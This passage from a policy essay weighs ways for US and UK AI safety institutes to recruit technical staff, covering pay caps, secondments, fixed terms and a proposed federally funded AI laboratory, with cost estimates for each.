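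American law already allows higher pay for a limited number of "critical" posts, normally up to $253,100 in 2026, but that is still less than METR's minimum for technical staff. A new scale modelled on FIRREA could go higher, and fees from the largest AI developers could fund it. Because the institute would then get income from the companies it tests, the law should set the amount and make payment compulsory.

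In the UK, rules and politics seem to be a bigger obstacle to higher pay than money. Giving each of 100 technical staff another £100,000 a year would cost the AI Security Institute (AISI) about £11.5 million, including employer's national insurance (a payroll tax). That is 17% of the £66 million annual budget given on its *About* page. The government has since promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would cover the raises for ten years if AISI spent the money on nothing else. But many researchers would then earn more than the prime minister, and a minister would have to defend that in public.

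Secondments let an institute borrow someone whose usual employer keeps their job open. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to borrow people from universities, nonprofits and state governments for up to two years, extendable by two more. The agency can reimburse the employer for some or all of the person's normal salary, even if it is above the federal cap. If 20 of the institute's staff came from nonprofits that paid them $394,000 each, full reimbursement would add about $4 million.

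The act does not cover staff of private companies, so CAISI can't use it to borrow from OpenAI or Anthropic. This avoids the worst conflict of interest, since a secondee from a lab would get their next performance review from the company they were testing. But it also means that CAISI has to borrow from places that are short of people themselves. If METR, the best-known independent evaluator, lent CAISI five of its 25 listed technical staff, it would lose a fifth of them. Secondments from universities would do less damage, particularly if the professors were on sabbatical.

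Fixed terms make a low salary easier to accept because the pay cut is temporary. Someone who left the $825,000 job for two years at the federal cap would give up about $1.26 million. Over a ten-year career with the other eight years at the lab, that is 15% of what they could have earned, close to the discount that Stern's biologists accepted to publish. The calculation assumes that a lab would take them back on the same terms and ignores any unvested shares they would lose.

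With two-year terms, the institute would have to replace 50 of its 100 technical staff every year. If each recruit needed four months to learn the work, a sixth of all technical staff time would go on learning, or about $3 million in salaries. Security vetting could add months to that. People who expect to return to a lab may also hesitate to offend it, though the SEC evidence suggests that some would try to impress it with tough work instead. Longer terms would reduce turnover. Many of the EU's contract agents can stay for up to six years, and terms that long would cut the institute's replacements to about 17 a year.

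The fourth remedy, which the Federation of American Scientists favours, is a federally funded research and development centre. The government sets the centre's goals, but a university or nonprofit runs it and employs the staff, so civil service pay rules don't apply. The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA. The federation's proposed National AI Laboratory would study how to evaluate models, look for security risks in American and foreign systems, and advise the Commerce Department on standards and export controls.

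The federation suggests two sizes for the new laboratory. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of around $130 million. That is about $186,000 per employee for everything, including offices and computers, which is less than the federal pay cap. If the new laboratory had the same budget and paid 200 researchers $394,000 each, it would have about $51 million left for its other 500 staff and all its computing. To compete for AI researchers, the laboratory would have to be much smaller than the Software Engineering Institute or much more expensive.

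The federation also argues that freedom to publish would attract people, and says many top researchers in industry have been looking for university jobs despite the lower pay. Some have, but the Census study suggests most academics who move to industry stay there. The freedom to publish would help the laboratory recruit, as it helps AISI, but the laboratory would still need to offer much better pay.

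Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement. The Commerce Department's cybersecurity centre, for example, published its first notice in April 2013 and awarded the contract in September 2014. The federation also warns that some existing centres have drifted from their original missions, and that agencies have renewed contracts without showing that they had properly considered the alternatives. When the Energy Department tightened its supervision of its laboratories, critics complained of micromanagement.

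Researchers at a separate laboratory would have some protection from politics because they would work for the university or nonprofit that ran it. The White House could not dismiss one of them as easily as it removed Burns, though it could still cut the laboratory's funding. But federal rules require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so CAISI would still need its own technical staff. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make CAISI harder for a future administration to close, but it would not by itself stop the White House from removing another director because of a past employer.
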